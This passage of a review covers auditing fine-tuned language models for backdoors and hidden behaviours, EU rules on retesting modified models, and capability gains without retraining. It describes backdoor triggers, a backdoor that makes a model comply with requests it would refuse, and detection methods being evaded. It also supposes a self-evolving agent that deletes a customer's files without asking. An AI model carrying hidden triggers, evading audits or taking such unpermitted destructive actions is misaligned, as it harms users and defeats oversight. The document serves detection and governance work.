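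The best method translated the main directions of the weight difference into words, accounting for how later layers change each direction. In 11 of 12 tests, the first ten words included one related to the hidden behaviour. Comparing the two models' output scores also worked well on the ordinary backdoors. One model mentioned whales on 94% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it, yet "whale" ranked first when the scores were compared on ordinary text.

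The controls changed how some other results could be interpreted. One backdoor made a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, and refusal words ranked high in the model's weight difference. With low-rank adapters, these words ranked just as high in the control, so their ranking showed only that the training had involved refusals. A method for finding the trigger ranked it as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. Each method failed against at least one attempt to hide a behaviour from it.

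Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how much harmless fine-tuned models have in common. Khilar ranked all tokens by how strongly a weight difference acts on them, and the rankings from two unrelated, harmless models had a correlation of 0.78. Most of the ranking therefore reflected the base model. The remedy is to compare each token's score $s$ with its mean $m$ and standard deviation $d$ across several harmless fine-tuned models:

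$$z = \frac{s - m}{d}$$

A token with a score of 5.0, a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a $z$ of only 0.4. A token with a score of 2.0, a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a $z$ of 6, so it is more suspicious despite its lower raw score. With this correction, the top token was part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

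Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that analysing weights works best on smaller models with reference models for comparison, and that the signs of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex models. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) proved in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* that, in the worst case, detecting a second function hidden in a network's excess capacity can be computationally infeasible.

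An auditor may also lack the earlier version, or have only released files in which rounding has hidden small updates. The exact earlier version isn't always necessary. Minder and colleagues could still identify false facts when they compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its chat training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a way to compare models of different designs, and recommends it as a first step before rigorous checks.

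### A direction is not a measured skill

Zhong and Raghunathan also used WeightWatch to explore what developers had changed in three public models: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each model on a million conversations. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the most extreme values and had GPT-5.1 summarise what these had in common.

The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, but for only one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. The researchers then gave the models 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The comparison led to a useful test and correctly identified Qwen as the most frequent emoji user, but it would not have predicted the large gap between OLMo and Llama.

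The number of maths-related directions was a poor guide to maths ability. Llama had 64 and Qwen had 23, yet in the layer-removal tests by Shrestha and colleagues, the intact Qwen-2.5-7B solved 89% of grade-school problems and the intact Llama-3.1-8B solved 79%. Qwen may have learned more of its maths before fine-tuning, and this kind of comparison can't detect what a model learned before then.

An ordinary skill may not trigger WeightWatch's alarm. If fine-tuning makes a model much better at maths, and the conversations used to set the normal ranges include maths questions, the activations that go with the new skill will count as normal. The alarm is better suited to behaviours that ordinary users rarely bring out.

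The weights that carry a trace may not be the ones that produce the behaviour. When Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. So an auditor who finds a suspicious direction still has to test the model, with prompts and probably some training, to learn what it can do.

### Dormant neurons that wake up

If fine-tuning put idle neurons to use, a simpler check might detect the change. An auditor could run both versions of the model on the same text and count the neurons that were dormant before fine-tuning and active afterwards. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of this idea, although one may exist. Related findings suggest that the check would often flag harmless changes and miss important ones.

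Even ordinary fine-tuning changes the role of many neurons. Li and Kim found that when Llama-2-7B became a chat model, some redundant neurons became useful and a similar number of useful ones became redundant. The auditor would therefore have to track individual neurons rather than the total number of redundant ones.

*Flash Interpretability* (2025) identified the token most strongly associated with each neuron of Llama 3.1 8B. After instruction tuning, this token was the same for 75.4% of neurons. The model has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, so the token changed for about 113,000 neurons. Many of these changes may be trivial, such as a swap between two nearly equal candidates, and the measure doesn't show whether a neuron is active. Still, the result suggests that an alarm based on individual neurons would need a baseline from harmless fine-tuning, as Khilar's method does.

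The dormancy score could also make a neuron look newly active when its own activity has not changed, because the score is relative to the layer's average. If fine-tuning makes a few very active neurons quieter, the average falls, and a dormant neuron's score can rise above the threshold.

The bigger problem is that the comparison can miss changes. Training 13 parameters improved a model's maths without needing idle neurons, and the place-name skill that Lo and colleagues removed came back mostly in neurons that were already in use. Most current models also have very few dead neurons to reactivate. A neuron that fires only on a specialised subject would stay inactive in both versions unless the auditor's text covered that subject.

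The alarm might work best on a ReLU model whose dead neurons someone deliberately reset before fine-tuning. But a reset replaces a neuron's incoming weights with random ones, so subtracting the old weights from the new would reveal it without running any text through the model.

A fair test would start with a model that had never seen a particular language. Researchers could fine-tune some copies on that language and others on the same amount of familiar text, then count the dormant neurons that became active in each group. The count would be useful as an alarm only if it were clearly higher in the copies that had learned the language. The difference would also have to appear on general text, since an auditor wouldn't know which language to try.

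## When a modified model must be tested again: the EU's compute rule

Testing a model thoroughly takes time and money, so regulators and companies need a way to decide which changes justify testing it again. The EU's rule of thumb for anyone who modifies another company's model is based on how much computing the modification took. Ordinary fine-tuning uses thousands of times less computing than the threshold, yet it can bring out important skills. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because the amount of computing is a poor predictor of how much a model's abilities will change.

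### The one-third rule

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that develops a model and releases it under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses computing power "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model".

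Some modifiers neither know the original figure nor have any way to estimate it. They use a fallback instead, measured in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications:

- The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. For models with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of that, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$.
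- For other general-purpose models, the fallback is about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, a third of the $10^{23}$ operations above which the Commission normally treats a text-generating model as general-purpose.

The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. If a model took $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train, a third of that is $1.7 \times 10^{26}$, but a modifier who can't find out the original training compute has to use a threshold 50 times lower.

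The Commission reasons that a modification this large probably changes the model enough for authorities and other companies to need new documentation, and probably uses enough new data to raise copyright questions. It also reasons that the original provider of a model with systemic risk can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change that risk. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

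Crossing the threshold requires new safety tests only if the original model poses systemic risk. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier has to document the modification, including any test results, publish a summary of the new training data and have a copyright policy. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model and reduce its risks.

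The rule doesn't apply to the original provider, whose model legally remains the same however much the provider trains it. But the provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing it for as long as the model exists. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's online service, the change may count as the provider's own, because the provider still controls the weights.

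These duties began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office, which supervises providers, prefers technical discussions and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

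Amendments to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but they mainly concern other parts of the law, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the one-third rule. The fallback figures may still change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note included a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for the year. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

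### How much fine-tuning a third allows

A transformer needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and about four more to compute the gradients. Training a model with $P$ parameters on $D$ tokens therefore takes about

$$C \approx 6\,P\,D$$

operations, a formula the Commission also gives. Qwen2.5-7B has 7.6 billion parameters, and its developer, Alibaba, trained it on about 18 trillion tokens. That took about $8.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so the threshold is $2.7 \times 10^{23}$. Fine-tuning all its weights on a billion tokens takes about $4.6 \times 10^{19}$, or 6,000 times less.

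When someone trains the same model further, $P$ cancels out, so the threshold is a third of the number of tokens used in the original training, or 6 trillion here. An equally large model trained on only 150 billion tokens would reach its threshold at 50 billion. The Commission defends a relative threshold by pointing out that the same extra data takes more compute on a larger model, but this doesn't explain why the threshold should be higher for a model of the same size that was trained longer. Long training also made OLMo-1B easier to damage by fine-tuning, so a smaller modification might change such a model more.

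Eliciting a skill can take far less computing than the threshold. The gradient-free search that improved 7- and 8-billion-parameter models at maths needed about 2,000 attempted solutions. Generating these at 300 tokens each with a model of this size takes about $9 \times 10^{15}$ operations, 30 million times less than the threshold.

The Commission's method of counting compute can also miss large changes. When a model is trained on a teacher model's answers, the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher, even though the new ability may have come from the teacher.

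### A real model near the threshold

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information and runs a news agency, has modified a large model far more thoroughly (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Thomson*). The company updated all the weights of Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000.

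| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 73.0% | 78.5% |
| Legal tasks for agents | 70.6% | 85.7% |
| Long documents | 53.0% | 75.3% |
| Political neutrality | 51.5% | 97.3% |
| Coding | 43.9% | 39.9% |

These changes probably count as significant under the Commission's general test. It is harder to tell whether the computing exceeded a third of the original. The team never used more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips, each of which can do about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If they had all run for three weeks (1.8 million seconds) at half that speed, the utilisation the Commission assumes in its own examples, the total would be

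$$368 \times 1.8\times10^{6} \times 2.25\times10^{15} \times 0.5 \approx 7.5\times10^{23}$$

Alibaba trained its previous generation of models on 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same number for this model, the original training took about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations (counting only the active parameters), and Thomson used about a fifth of that. Thomson would be above the threshold if the original training used fewer than about 22 trillion tokens.

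Even under the fallback thresholds, whether a company becomes a provider can depend on facts about the original model that the company may not know. Thomson's compute is more than 20 times the threshold for ordinary models but well below the threshold for models with systemic risk.

### The case for a high threshold

The main defence of the high threshold in the European Commission's *General FAQ* is that it lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without heavy paperwork. This is a good argument against simply lowering it, because most fine-tuning is harmless, such as teaching a model a company's product names or style of writing. No compute threshold separates the modifications that matter from those that don't. A threshold of a billion tokens, for example, would cover a publisher that trains a model on its archive but still miss the 2,000-attempt search.

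The original provider also keeps its own duties. The Commission's reasoning implies that this provider can foresee what modifications below the threshold will do, but there is little evidence for this. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examined the question in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They knew of no technique that would let providers predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that anyone would develop one soon.

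Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models directly, either by their scores in different subjects or by their answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that don't appear in average scores. If both models answer 80 of 100 questions correctly but miss entirely different ones, 40 answers have changed between right and wrong. The approach requires extensive testing, and they leave it to policymakers to decide how much change is too much.

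Predicting the change from the amount of computing or data would take fewer resources, but researchers would first have to measure how well such predictions work. They would probably need to study elicitation and teaching separately.

In principle, the Commission can already act on a modification that uses little compute, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the general test is whether the change is significant. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), a group of compliance professionals, make this point in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. They suggest that businesses either document every modification as a precaution, or assume provider duties only when a modification passes the compute threshold or clearly changes a model's behaviour, generality or risks. The second option is cheaper, but a business that hasn't tested its model may not know about an important change.

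### Triggers in the EU code and company frameworks

Other rules use time or measured ability to decide when to test again. One is the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to run lighter tests on models with systemic risk at points they choose, based for example on time, training compute or the tools a model can use. They also agree to update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed. They have to update it sooner if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance after further training.

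AI companies' own safety frameworks have used several triggers. The table shows some past versions. Effective compute means the amount of computing, adjusted for improvements in training methods.

| Framework | When the company planned to test again |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Every doubling of effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
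| Anthropic, October 2024 | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New frontier models, major changes in how a model is available (such as releasing its weights), and updates with unexpectedly large gains |

The companies revise these frameworks often. Google DeepMind's 2025 versions, for example, relied on alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

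A modification at the EU threshold raises total training compute to 1.33 times the original, which is less than any multiple in the table. On compute alone, the EU rule is therefore stricter than these company rules were. But the companies also recognised that a compute threshold can miss improvements that need little compute, so two of them added a time limit. A time limit ensures that gradual improvements get tested, but a short fine-tuning run can still change a model the day after a test.

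A trigger based on unexpected gains targets what matters most, but someone has to detect the gain first. Quick automatic tests may not be enough, especially if they are multiple-choice. All these frameworks also cover only the company's own models. Once the weights are public, the company can't require others to follow its testing schedule.

### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

A developer can try to estimate the effects of later fine-tuning before publicly releasing a model's weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI report fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

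Even then, it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below "High" capability in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have been slightly more capable in biology but didn't substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

This is much better evidence than prompting alone would give. But strictly speaking, the test shows only what the model can do at least. It works as an upper limit only if all of the following hold:

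- The testers have at least as much skill, data and computing as the people who might later modify the model.
- They test the subjects that turn out to matter.
- They give the model tools as good as those later users will have.
- Training methods don't improve much after the test.

A large AI company can probably meet the first condition for most potential misusers, though perhaps not for a government with secret data. The last condition becomes less likely to hold each year after release, and nobody can recall public weights. A company that keeps its weights private can repeat the test with newer methods and restrict access if necessary.

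The comparison with other open-weight models changes less over time. If a new training method improves all the models about equally, the release still adds little to what people could already do, although the total danger may have grown.

Worst-case tests also cover far less additional training than the original provider remains responsible for under the EU rule. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted training on up to 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. Someone modifying Qwen2.5-7B could train it on 20,000 times as much text without reaching the one-third threshold.

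### Products that are retrained every few hours

All these approaches assume a finished model to test, but some products never have one. One example in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers use reinforcement learning to update the model from users' reactions, in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. With this training, the product made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

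In 2021, the ride service Lyft introduced an algorithm that learns from each match between a driver and a passenger. Lyft ran extensive experiments before using it worldwide. Both systems have narrow tasks, so a bad update is unlikely to do much harm outside them.

A product updated every two hours goes through 12 versions a day, so a test that takes a day can cover at most one version in 12. The EU rule offers little help. If the company is the model's original provider, all these versions count as the same model. If it is modifying another company's model, the Commission doesn't explain whether the compute used for successive updates is added together. A company that trained Qwen2.5-7B on a billion tokens per update would reach the threshold after about 500 days if it is, and never if each update is counted separately.

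The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment if its provider planned the changes and covered them in the initial assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) argues that this rule works less well for general-purpose systems, which have no initial assessment for a specific purpose to compare against.

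Even a planned update to one system can cause problems in another. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital system estimates how risky an operation is, and a second system uses this estimate to trigger alarms about patients. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second, though unchanged, may then become less reliable because its developers tested it with the old estimates.

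One practical approach is to run quick tests on every version and fuller tests at intervals. The quick tests should compare each version with the last fully tested one, not with its immediate predecessor. If each update lowers a safety score by 0.05 points, an alarm triggered by a one-point drop will never go off between neighbouring versions, but 360 updates over 30 days will lower the score by 18 points. Comparing weights and activations could also help show what has changed.

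Large language models still rarely learn this way, partly because new training makes them lose old skills. Thomson's developers call their method continual learning, but they trained the model in separate stages, and each stage produced a complete model they could test.

### Gains that need no training

A model can also become more useful without any change to its weights. In *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three main sources of such gains: more computation while the model answers, better surrounding software, and access to restricted resources such as classified data.

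The first can be large when answers are easy to check. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With a 5% chance of success per attempt, at least one of 60 attempts succeeds about 95% of the time. Someone still has to recognise the correct answer, which is easy when the answer is a program with automatic tests but may be hard when it is a legal argument. Goemans and colleagues report that a more elaborate way of combining attempts let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

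Big Sleep is an example of better software. This Google DeepMind system gives a language model tools for reading and debugging code, and in 2024 it became the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Gains made without training don't count towards the one-third threshold. A developer can test the model with some tools and techniques before release, but can't predict every one that users will later add.

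Agents that save what they learn can keep changing their behaviour while their weights stay fixed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on these agents. Such an agent may write notes to itself, build new tools or turn a successful procedure into a standing rule. A harmless lesson can become dangerous when the agent applies it too widely. For example, an agent might learn in a practice environment that it can delete files without asking, save this as a general rule, and later delete a customer's files.

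Testing only the underlying model, or testing the agent before it had saved the rule, would miss this problem. Even deleting the rule might not be enough if the agent had already copied it into other notes or tools. The survey recommends repeated tests that follow such a change over time, including after the agent starts learning again.

Developers also need to decide how much effort a test should assume. Goemans and colleagues think that looking for the most a model could ever do is becoming impractical. They prefer to ask what someone could get the model to do with given resources and time. The answer can change even if nobody modifies the model, because computing gets cheaper and good software spreads, so developers need to repeat the test as this happens.
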